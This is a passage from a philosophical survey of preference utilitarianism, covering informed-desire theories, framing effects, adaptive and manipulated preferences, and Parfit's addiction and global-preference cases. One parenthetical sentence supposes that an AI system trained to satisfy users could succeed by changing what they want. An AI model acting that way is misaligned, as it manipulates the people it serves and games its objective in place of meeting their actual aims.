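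Hare counted the desires people would have if they were perfectly prudent, by which he meant fully informed and unconfused. In *Moral Thinking*, he also distinguished what someone wants now for the present, what she will want later for that later time, and what she wants now for the later time. He thought a prudent person gives priority to satisfying the first two.

Suppose Clara wants to still be painting at sixty, but by then she will want to garden instead. On Hare's view, she should now plan for the garden. Planning for later preferences is sensible for someone who is about to eat too much and will later want not to have a stomach ache. But Clara could know exactly what she will want at sixty and still not care, so Hare's principle requires more than correct information. Hare could support the principle with conditional reflection, but it would then be open to the same doubts.

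Richard Brandt's filter, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is closer to a psychological experiment. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments, without anyone praising or blaming her. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive. Clara's desire might fade if, whenever she picked up a brush, she remembered how she acquired the desire, just as a person's fear of dogs can fade after meeting many friendly ones.

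Brandt wanted a test that didn't rely on any value judgments, and he largely succeeded. But it is then unclear why passing the test should matter. Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vividly imagining the workings of other people's digestive systems might put someone off eating in company. This wouldn't show that enjoying dinner with friends was a mistake. A desire can also pass the test just because it resists change. Brandt accepted that such a desire counts as rational, even if the person acquired it through an error in childhood.

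In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) asks what the informed person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

Making the informed self an adviser has an advantage. A fully informed Clara doesn't need drawing lessons because she already knows what they teach, but she may want the actual Clara to have some. She might also have lost interest in art herself, yet want the actual Clara to go on painting because giving it up would make her miserable. So Clara's desire to paint could fail Brandt's test but pass Railton's.

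The blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) doubts that Lonnie's case tells us anything about ultimate aims. Lonnie wants milk because he mistakenly thinks it will make him feel better, so his mistake is about means, and Railton denied that ultimate ends can be rational or irrational. The same doubt applies to the adviser. If the adviser wants Clara's actual ultimate aims to succeed, she corrects only mistakes about means. If the adviser relies on aims that she acquired by becoming fully informed, we need to know why Clara should care about them.

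### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sidgwick thought that what is desirable for someone is what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Philosophers including David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb have argued that nobody could have such a forecast of all the lives open to them.

David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls an example he once used to make the same point. (He is not the Sobel who wrote about Hare's archangels.) To compare all the first kisses she might have, a woman would have to experience each of them as someone who had never kissed anyone before. She could do this only once. We could imagine her forgetting each kiss before the next and regaining all her memories at the end. But someone who remembers a hundred first kisses may no longer be able to tell what any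 of them meant to a person who had known only one.

Whole lives are even harder to compare because, as Rosati stressed, people's experiences and characters affect what they notice and care about. A woman who remembers life in a convent and life on a trading floor must judge them from the standpoint of some character, and each life would have given her a different one. This resembles the problem Olga and Neil raised for Harsanyi's observer, except that it arises among one person's possible lives.

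A modest reply is that people don't need to know everything. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only that the person imagine the options accurately. Someone who has lived in both Leeds and Lisbon can usually say which she prefers without having lived everywhere else. But when two lives are very different, there may be no fact about which one a person would prefer if informed. Preference utilitarians can accept some such gaps, but they can't then say that either life satisfies her preferences better.

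Even if a fully informed self is possible, she may be so different from the actual person that her preferences seem alien. Sobel suggested in 1994 that she might regard our ordinary condition as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and think we would be better off dead. Railton's adviser is supposed to consider what she would want if she were about to take the actual person's place, with all that person's limitations. This may make her kinder, but it doesn't guarantee she will value what the actual person values.

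Sobel now thinks that critics exaggerate the danger of alienation. People who have never tried butter pecan ice cream don't usually feel alienated when they learn that they would love it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might be alien. This is convincing when the information tells us what would suit the tastes we already have, but less so when it would change those tastes. Rosati later proposed that a correction should count only if the actual person, reflecting in ordinary good conditions, would care about what she would want after it. This gives people some control over how we correct their preferences, but two people with the same mistaken desire may then be open to different corrections.

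### Why correct people's ultimate preferences?

Regan agrees that people should think carefully about what they ultimately want, but he doubts that a preference theorist can explain why. Clara's actual ultimate preferences are the only ones she has. If we satisfy the preferences she would have after therapy and frustrate the ones she has now, it is unclear what good this does her.

We could answer that people are happier when they act on their true preferences. Regan replies that this isn't always so. Therapy might replace Clara's modest wish to paint decent landscapes with an ambition she can never achieve. The answer also treats happiness as the real good, whereas philosophers turned to preferences partly because they thought that good experiences weren't all that mattered.

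The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts that conclusion. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) argues that Harsanyi's reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones are also reasons for replacing informed preferences with happiness. Ng thinks that if we discount preferences that come from ignorance, we should also discount those that come from irrational tendencies, such as giving too little weight to our future welfare or pursuing biological fitness at the expense of our welfare. Harsanyi could answer that ignorance gets in the way of people's own aims, while these tendencies may be among their aims. But if that is why ignorance matters, he has a reason to correct mistakes about means and no clear reason to correct anything else.

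David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raised the problem for everyone who thinks that desires create value. In an analogy that Sobel describes, it makes sense to check the batteries in your watch because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you wouldn't need to check. Similarly, we have a good reason to improve people's desires if those desires help them detect what is good. Enoch asks why people's actual desires aren't enough if desires make things good.

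One could reply that informed desires give more plausible verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says that adjusting a theory until it gives the right answers doesn't provide a rationale for the adjustment. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our concept of value instead of describing it.

Sobel answers that mistaken desires are, in a sense, not desires for the thing itself. For example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, and we can learn whether she wants the real one by giving her accurate information. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. We would let the taster clear her palate between flavours, and vary the order, without assuming that there is a flavour she ought to like.

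Enoch rejects this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey agrees with Sobel that theories basing value on people's attitudes have their own reason to idealize those attitudes, but he rejects the usual way of doing so.

Sobel's answer works well for the woman and her sweetheart, but less well for desires that people don't yet have. He also thinks that someone with no desire for pineapple would benefit from eating it if she would love the taste. That seems right, but the natural explanation is that she would enjoy it. We can't say she already wants pineapple and is only confused about what it is like. His answer also doesn't count against Clara's desire. She has painted for years and knows exactly what it involves. Her mistake was about her parents, and the desire it left her with is for painting as it really is.

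The main arguments for satisfying preferences don't clearly support correcting Clara's preferences either. If people's desires are evidence of what is worth having, as Mill thought, a desire that began with a mistake may be poor evidence. But then preferences aren't what ultimately matters. People who bargain from self-interest bargain for what they actually want, and Clara won't give up anything to satisfy a preference she doesn't have. Elstein's version of Hare's argument allows us to correct preferences that don't match a person's interests, but we first need to know what those interests are.

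Harsanyi's argument from unanimity applies only to people whose preferences obey expected utility theory. If people's actual preferences are inconsistent, a follower of Harsanyi has to replace them with consistent ones.

### Choices that depend on how we present the options

There is plenty of evidence of inconsistency. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. The researchers randomly assigned students to groups. They asked students in one group to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and gave each student in another group a mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 when choosing and $7.12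 when selling.

In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. The researchers varied both the time of day at which the workers chose and the time at which the snack would arrive. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar:

| When the snack would arrive | Chose after lunch | Chose in the late afternoon |
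|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 26% | 42% |
| Late afternoon | 56% | 78% |

It makes sense to order something more filling for a time when you expect to be hungry. But workers choosing a snack for the following week were also more likely to order an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they chose, although that hunger would have passed by then.

Defaults can also affect what people choose. In an online experiment reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate.

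It is unclear how large such effects usually are. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of interventions that change how people encounter their options, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They estimated an average of only 0.04, though they thought some interventions might still work. This difference matters a lot for policy, but anyone who wants to satisfy the students' preferences still has to decide what the mug is worth to them, and the experiment gives no reason to think that $7.12 is too high rather than that $3.12 is too low.

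The same problem arises for the consistency that Harsanyi's argument requires. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed four gambles, which we can describe using a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

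Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Savage did too at first. But the gambles in each pair differ only if one of the first eleven tickets wins, and for those tickets, choosing between 1 and 2 is the same as choosing between 3 and 4. Expected utility theory therefore requires someone who prefers 1 to 2 to prefer 3 to 4 as well.

When Savage saw the gambles laid out like this, he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and thought he had corrected an error. He could have become just as consistent by keeping his preference for gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2, because the theory requires changing one of the two preferences but doesn't specify which.

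### The rational agent inside

Many economists respond to such findings with what Infante and colleagues, following Daniel Hausman, call preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Cass Sunstein and Thaler, for example, want to help people avoid decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to choose the most prominent food, and they recommend that the director arrange the food to make customers better off by their own standards.

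Infante and colleagues object that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has all the relevant information, flawless reasoning and complete self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front, he makes no mistake in reasoning by following it.

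So there may be no hidden preference for the director to discover. SuperReasoner could make himself consistent by adopting a fixed preference for fruit, but he could just as well adopt one for cake, and neither would show what Joe wanted all along.

This argument doesn't affect every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that people are making a mistake when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for exactly the same electricity. These customers want to pay less, and that aim, like Ahmed's, determines which choice is correct.

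Hausman replied that we can often identify such an aim without assuming that there is a rational agent inside the person. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can reasonably say that he would choose fruit if he were thinking clearly, because health and appearance matter more to him than sweets.

In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues fill in the story differently. In front of the mirror, Joe notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he is hungry and thinks life should have room for small pleasures and a little spontaneity. He would regret it there if he hadn't brought enough money for cake. Asking him which mood reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

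This reply is strongest if Joe really is so evenly divided. If he regrets the cake in almost every situation except at the counter, Hausman's reading seems better, though this assumes that a view he holds in many situations has more authority than one he holds in a few. Preference utilitarians could defend that assumption by saying that it respects more of what Joe wants over time, but they would have to count his preferences at different times, as Hare did. Sugden avoids the question by valuing Joe's opportunity to choose instead.

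*The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) argues that preferences can be purified without assuming a hidden agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. Changing her intention about the cake would make her attitudes consistent, and we don't need to suppose that she secretly intended to choose fruit.

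But she would also be consistent if she gave up her intention to stay healthy, so we need a way to tell which change is smaller. Savage's case is harder because he could restore consistency by reversing either of two preferences. The paper acknowledges that several sets of consistent attitudes may be equally close to a person's actual ones. It also asks why it should matter to her welfare what she would prefer if she were consistent, given that she isn't.

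Its answer is to treat purified preferences as evidence about welfare, as Hausman does. He denies that satisfying someone's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is what makes her life go well, but he thinks people's preferences are a good though fallible guide to their welfare when they are well informed, consistent and thinking about their own good. This makes it easy to explain why we should correct mistakes, just as we should check a watch that might be wrong. But on this view, a cafeteria director who moves the cake to the back of the counter needs some reason to believe that fruit is better for Joe, and what Joe says in front of the mirror is only part of the evidence.

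## Preferences shaped by circumstances or by other people

A person's preference can seem a poor guide to what they should get because of how they came to have it, even if they have made no mistake about the facts. In the cycling example, the teacher ought to drive because 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Now suppose John stops minding the wait. His −3 becomes 0, the sum becomes 4 + 0 − 2 = +2, and the teacher ought to cycle, although only John's preference has changed and nobody has given him anything he wanted.

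This would be fine if John had found a good book. But he might have stopped minding because he has waited so often that he no longer expects anything else, or because the secretary has spent all term persuading him that a student's time is worthless. The sum is +2 in each case. Preference utilitarians who count only the direction and strength of preferences can't object to one of these histories and accept the others. (An AI system trained to satisfy its users could do well in the same way, by changing what they want.)

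They can reply that the secretary frustrates John's other preferences, such as his wish that people respect him. That's a fair answer as long as he still has that wish, but the secretary could also have removed it.

Ignoring John's new attitude doesn't help either. His indifference added nothing to the sum, so if we refuse to count it because of its history, the sum is still +2. To get back to −1, we have to count a dislike of waiting that he no longer has, or decide that waiting is bad for him whether he minds it or not.

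### The fox and the grapes

The best-known discussion is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, an essay in Sen and Williams's volume. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we go by his preferences, he loses nothing when we keep the grapes from him. Elster doubts that the fox's opinion can justify this, since he thinks the grapes are sour only because he couldn't have them. A preference that has adjusted to what the person can get, as the fox's did, is called an adaptive preference.

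A preference can change after circumstances change without being adaptive in this sense. Suppose a farm worker who prefers the country moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. The change is adaptive if he just gets used to wherever he is, in which case moving back will reverse his preference. If he has instead learned what city life is like, he will probably still prefer it after he moves back.

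Elster also separates adaptation from what he calls character planning. A man who misses a promotion may come to think that the top job wasn't worth having. This happens "behind his back", because he is escaping from frustration without having decided to change. Or he may recognize his frustration, understand its cause, and deliberately learn to enjoy the leisure that his lesser job allows. Elster thinks the man can do this without losing any autonomy. People who adapt usually devalue what they can't have, and often lower their aspirations more than their situation requires, whereas people who plan try to make more of what they can have.

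Elster admits he has no general criterion for autonomous wants, but he offers some partial tests. If someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, her want can't result from a lack of alternatives. He also suggests, tentatively, that losing some options shouldn't reverse a person's preferences. He imagines a free man who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, the man comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last.

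This second test excludes the guard's case but not the secretary's, because Elster allows a preference to fade into indifference, which is all that happens to John. Elster has a separate reason to object to the secretary, since he condemns deliberate manipulation by other people as a violation of autonomy, but preference utilitarians don't recognise reasons of that kind.

Elster's main argument against them concerns the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that industry made people materially better off but made their wants grow even faster. Here are some invented figures for total satisfaction that fit his description:

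| Way of life | Judged by pre-industrial wants | Judged by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 10 | 4 |
| Early industrial | 8 | 7 |
| Fully industrial | 6 | 9 |

People were satisfied to degree 10 before the change and 7 after it, but would then have hated to go back. A utilitarian who compares these totals has to regret the change. A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings gets no answer, because the ranking depends on whether we consult their old wants or their new ones. Elster rejects both results. He thinks the new wants freed people from resignation, and that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction, since otherwise we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

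The point about tranquillisers is the more persuasive part of this argument. It's less clear that early factory workers were frustrated because they had become autonomous. They may have had unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, in which case a utilitarian could discount their frustration as the result of a mistake. Elster concedes that this reply leaves a gap in his case.

### Content or ancestry

Barry doesn't think adaptation discredits a preference. He points out that the fox called only one bunch sour and would presumably have been delighted to find another nearer the ground. He also objects, more generally, that people acquire nearly all their preferences through causes they didn't choose. Mexicans grow up liking enchiladas and English children grow up liking fish fingers, and there is nothing wrong with either taste.

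Planning one's character doesn't avoid such causes, because the wish to have different wants must also have a cause. It also doesn't guarantee good results. Barry imagines someone who trains himself to like margarine for the sake of his health, not knowing that the manufacturing process makes it harmful. He concludes that whether an adaptive want is good "depends on its content and not its ancestry".

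Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, criticises Elster on similar grounds. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people give up ambitions like this when they find out what they can do, and they are often better off for it, even though their preferences have changed much as the fox's did when it couldn't reach the grapes. She thinks it was different when people under feudalism didn't aspire to political equality, because they had a right to it.

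Barry and Nussbaum seem right that we can't condemn a preference just because it adapted to circumstances. But judging preferences by their content requires a view about what is worth wanting, and we can't derive that view just from what people want. Barry can accept this because he claims only that it is better to satisfy the wants people already have. He discusses a housewife who, after many years of domestic chores, gets satisfaction only from keeping her house spotless. Even if it is a pity that she wants so little, she may now be better off with a clean house than with someone pestering her to take up new goals.

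This is good advice about how to treat her. It doesn't help us decide how to bring up her daughter, whose wants will depend on what we do. Barry's thesis leaves that question aside, but a preference utilitarian choosing between two upbringings has to answer it.

### People who accept their deprivation

Barry doubts that resignation about material goods is very common. He notes that poor people in Britain spend a larger share of their income on the national lottery than richer people, which suggests that they know very well what more money would do for them.

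Amartya Sen thinks resignation is a serious problem, especially for women in poor countries. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argues that people who see no prospect of change may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible. This protects them from disappointment, but it makes their deprivation hard to detect by measuring how far their desires are fulfilled. If a sick woman has learned to want treatment with strength 1 and an equally sick man wants it with strength 4, a preference utilitarian with only one dose will give it to him.

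Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to Nussbaum, 45.6% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective answer. Yet widows in India tend to be particularly deprived of food and medical care.

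The contrast is startling, but it isn't direct evidence about preferences. A woman can think her health is normal and still want a doctor. She may also know she is ill and not want to tell an interviewer. Nussbaum remarks that women living under oppression often say one thing in front of their oppressors and another to people they trust. The claim that the widows were less healthy rests on how widows generally fare, and Nussbaum reports no medical examination to support it.

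Later surveys don't show the same pattern. Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, used national data from 2004 and found that illness was 13% more common among older widows than older widowers. *Association of multi-morbidity, social participation, functional and mental health*, which covers Indians aged 45 and over, reports that 24.7% of widowed people and 16.2% of married people rated their own health as poor, as did 19.5% of women and 17.1% of men.

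Sen could answer that women have come to expect more since 1944, or that they still understate how ill they are. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) confirms that expectations influence how people rate their health, which makes such ratings hard to interpret. So Sen's general point doesn't depend on the widows, but nobody should take the gap between 45.6% and 2.5% as typical.

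Nussbaum gives a more direct example from a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, where she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they kept flies off their food and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they wouldn't have chosen to go back to their old way of life.

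A preference utilitarian could approve of the programme because the women preferred their new situation once they knew about it. That preference alone is weak support, since the farm worker who gets used to wherever he lives also prefers the city while he's there. But the women had learned something about dirt and disease that they wouldn't forget if the water failed again, so their new preference seems to come more from learning than from habit.

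Nussbaum thinks information about health doesn't explain everything that changed. People may first come to see their situation as bad, and then see themselves as citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti, one of the women she describes, always hated her husband's violence but didn't at first think of it as a violation of her rights. Nussbaum therefore defends a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as being healthy and safe from assault, with an argument that doesn't start from people's desires. She still gives desires a supporting role, partly out of respect for the people who have them.

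Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders not to assume that deprived people cannot think for themselves. For example, a woman who always eats last may be making a sensible choice among bad options, rather than acting on a belief that her hunger matters less than her husband's. She may have worked out that she would lose his support if they quarrelled, and that she and her children need his support even more than the food.

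Khader thinks development workers may question preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, but should do so together with the people concerned and find out why they want what they want. A preference utilitarian can agree with much of this. The woman who eats last to avoid a quarrel would rather eat with everyone else and not quarrel, and we can count that preference too. This doesn't help a woman who really doesn't mind eating last. Khader can question her acceptance because hunger is bad for people, but a preference utilitarian needs some other reason.

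### Telling manipulation from persuasion

The secretary's campaign seems worse than ordinary adaptation because she shaped John's preference on purpose. Philosophers have suggested several ways to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence.

One approach is to reject any preference that another person deliberately produced for their own ends. Another is to ask whether the person would endorse the preference on learning how it arose. John Christman defends a version of this test, in which the person must not feel alienated from the preference when they reflect on its history, and nothing may distort that reflection. A third approach, which Alfred Mele develops in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is to ask whether the process bypassed the person's capacity to control their own mental life, as hypnosis might but giving them reasons to consider would not.

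These tests can disagree. Suppose the department wants fewer complaints, so it fills the waiting room with an odourless gas that makes students placid. After a term, John no longer minds waiting, even after the gas has gone. When he learns about the gas, he says he's glad, because his impatience used to spoil his afternoons.

John's new attitude fails a test based on its history, because the department produced it for its own convenience. It also fails Mele's test, since nobody gave John a reason to be patient. But John endorses it, so it seems to pass Christman's. Christman can reply that the gas may have distorted John's reflection too, by making him placid about everything, including the gas itself. To tell, we would need to know whether he can still get angry about other things people have done to him.

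If he can, his endorsement seems to deserve some weight. Many people are grateful for tastes their parents gave them before they could reason about anything. But his endorsement doesn't excuse the department, which had no way of knowing he would be glad. We can blame the people who caused a preference and still think it now matters whether they satisfy it.

The history test is also too strict in some cases. Suppose the secretary, who also wants fewer complaints, truthfully tells John that the teacher has been up all night with a sick baby. She has shaped his preference for her own ends, but she did it by giving him a good reason, so he has no grounds to object. Mele's test gives a better result here, though it also casts doubt on preferences formed by ordinary upbringing, which routinely bypasses a small child's reasoning.

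Preference utilitarians could adopt any of these tests, but they would have to explain why autonomy should affect how much a preference counts. They would also have to decide what to count in place of a preference that fails the test.

### Learning to want less

In the cases so far, other people or circumstances have changed what someone wants. If satisfaction is all that matters, people should also be willing to replace their own wants with ones that are easier to satisfy.

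Rawls, in *Social unity and primary goods*, makes this objection using a formula he adapts from the economist Kenneth Arrow:

*w* = *u*(*x*, *y*)

Here *w* is a person's overall satisfaction, *x* is a list of her circumstances and *y* describes the person herself, including her abilities and desires. She can raise *w* by improving *x*, for example by earning more, or by changing *y* so that she is content with what she has. If only total satisfaction matters, an equal increase is equally good either way. People who accepted this standard would be what Rawls calls "bare persons", willing to give up any commitment for greater satisfaction.

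Barry answers this with his football fan, who has no reason to switch to a winning team. He adds that a good general wants his army to win, but it doesn't follow that an excellent general would change sides whenever his army was losing. Barry also recalls a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter asks the Devil for success and wakes up in the body of a rock star. The songwriter hasn't got what he wanted, which was to succeed as himself.

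Parents likewise often encourage their children to aim at things that are hard to achieve, which makes the children less likely to be fully satisfied. Barry sees no inconsistency in doing this and then hoping that the children succeed.

All this is a good defence of Barry's own thesis, but he concedes that Rawls's objection succeeds against anyone who wants to maximise satisfaction even when this means changing people's preferences. Preference utilitarians could avoid the objection by holding preferences fixed, as Barry does. But then they couldn't evaluate schools, advertising or any other practice that affects what people come to want.

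### The artist who might become a banker

People usually have preferences about what to want, so perhaps we should judge these cases by those preferences. The secretary would then wrong John because John didn't want to become someone who puts up with anything. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, agrees that preferences about what to want matter a great deal. A committed artist, for example, wants to go on caring about art, and a good friend wants to go on caring about her friend. But he argues that such preferences make it impossible to measure someone's welfare satisfactorily by how far their preferences are satisfied.

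In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's values and then do well. If we use gambles to measure how Paul now values each life, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, he gives 0.8 to his present life and only 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's values. If he went to business school, he would come to give the banker's life 1.

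If we judge each life by the values Paul would have while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This ignores his wish to remain someone who loves art. If we use his present values throughout, business school lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But once he is a banker, we would be judging him badly off by standards he no longer accepts, even though he thinks he has the best possible life.

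Averaging the two sets of values doesn't work well either. Suppose Paul has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. If we weight his values by how long he holds them, evening classes in art appreciation would still improve his welfare after ten years as a banker, even though he now sees no point in them.

Not every change of taste causes this problem. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and plans to celebrate her birthday at a fish restaurant. If she comes to prefer steak before then, we can take her to whichever restaurant she will enjoy more because, unlike Paul, she applies the same standard before and after the change.

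Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced Paul or undermined his ability to think, because if someone had, we might have reason to stick with his earlier values. The difficulty therefore remains even without manipulation. He proposes measuring welfare by a list of things that people with very different values can recognise as important, such as health, leisure, time with family and friends, and the ability to develop the values one wants to have. To the objection that such a list doesn't fully respect anyone's own view of their life, he replies that no measure based on preferences does either, once people's values can change. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to choose the weights, and Paul the artist and Paul the banker would choose differently.

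### Creating preferences in order to satisfy them

Christoph Fehige's "A Pareto Principle for Possible People" (1998) keeps preferences as the standard but avoids some of these results. Suppose we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Her new preference is satisfied, but we don't seem to have done her any good. Fehige concludes that having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference, and that only frustrated preferences make things worse. In his words, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers."

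This explains why advertisers don't benefit us merely by creating a desire and then selling us the product. It also removes one reason to tamper with John's preferences. If the secretary gets John to want the teacher to cycle, with strength 3, the ride satisfies preferences with a total strength of 7 instead of 4, but Fehige would count the extra 3 as no gain.

But his view notoriously implies that, if only preferences matter, it would have been better if nobody had ever existed, because everyone who lives has some frustrated preferences and satisfied ones can't make up for them. Most people find it easier to believe that something good has happened when a child grows up to love music and gets to play it. One could say that the enjoyment makes this good, which would also explain what is missing in Kate's case, but that gives up the idea that only preferences matter.

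Fehige's view also gives no reason against removing people's preferences. While John dislikes waiting, the least frustrating option for the teacher is to drive, which frustrates preferences with a total strength of 4. Once the gas has made John indifferent, the teacher can cycle and frustrate only Mary's preference of strength 2. Someone who cares only about avoiding frustration should therefore welcome the gas, and should prefer that it work on Mary too.

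## Preferences that harm oneself or others

### The contented addict

Parfit has an example much like Kate's pill, except that the new desire is very strong, comes back every day, and is one you would rather not have. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake each morning with an intense desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour, but he will give you enough of the drug to prevent that.

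You would probably refuse, and if he injected you anyway, you would go on wishing he hadn't. But this wish might be fairly weak, since the addiction does you little harm beyond the nuisance of carrying the drug around. Suppose the wish has a strength of 2 each day and the craving 9. If we add up all your desires, you gain 9 − 2 = 7 every day, so he has done you a favour. Parfit calls theories that add up desires in this way Summative, and finds this conclusion implausible.

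A preference theory could try to avoid the problem of harmful preferences by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state, and would also prefer not to have this desire. If the desire didn't count, the theory would imply that being in great pain couldn't be bad for him.

Parfit would instead count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Your preference not to be an addict is global, and he thinks we can ignore the morning cravings because you already considered them when you formed that preference.

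Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that a single morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole. He also doubts that the case is possible, because it is hard to imagine strongly wanting something, knowing you are getting it while you still want it, and feeling no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, you are like someone who craves coffee every morning and always has some. You may wish you didn't crave it, but people with a severe religious upbringing sometimes wish the same about innocent pleasures, and Heathwood doesn't see why such a wish should override stronger daily desires.

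The coffee comparison is a good one, but the case may still be possible. You could crave the injection without wanting the experience of having it, much as Quinn's radio man wants radios to be on without wanting to listen to them. It would then be hard to see how the injections benefited you.

Parfit's other example is a choice between fifty wonderful years and an endless life with a few small pleasures each day. If the second life is long enough, it contains more satisfaction in total, but he would prefer the first. Heathwood asks us to compare the fifty years with a life twice as long in which each year is 95% as good. The longer life seems better. We can repeat this step, each time doubling the length and reducing the quality of each year by 5%. After ninety steps, each year is only about 1% as good as at the start, but each life seemed better than the one before. Someone who agrees at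 every step and still prefers the original fifty years has preferences that run in a circle, so they can't all determine which life is best.

### Choosing badly with full information

Global preferences can also be strange. Rawls imagines a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. Parfit also imagines someone who, knowing the alternatives, would most prefer a life in which he causes other people as much pain as he can without anyone finding out. If the best life for someone is the one he would prefer when fully informed, then each of these men would have the best life for him by living this way.

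One could reply that no real person with full information would choose such a life. Parfit doesn't think this is enough, because if we agree that the life would be bad for the man in the imaginary case, we have rejected the theory.

In *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Heathwood (2005) accepts that people like the grass-counter can be well off. He thinks the grass-counter's life seems so poor because we also judge lives by their achievement, dignity and virtue. Stopping him from counting would probably harm him. Heathwood also holds that a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children is doing well. This is part of what makes the case so outrageous, and we couldn't explain the injustice if we thought the terrorist was doing badly.

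This is a reasonable defence of a theory of well-being, but preference utilitarians can't use all of it. Heathwood can say that the terrorist is well off without saying that this is good, because he thinks the value of a situation may also depend on what people deserve. Preference utilitarians think the terrorist's satisfaction makes the outcome better, even if the children's suffering makes it much worse.

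### Whether anyone can sacrifice themselves

In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), Overvold raised a different problem for theories that identify people's interests with what they most want, all things considered. In his best-known example, a father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and have happy lives.

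The father seems to have sacrificed himself. But he acted voluntarily, so he did what he most wanted to do. He also knew what would happen, so we can't say that better information would have changed what he wanted. If what he most wants when informed is best for him, then dying was best for him and he sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies to everyone who knowingly gives something up for others.

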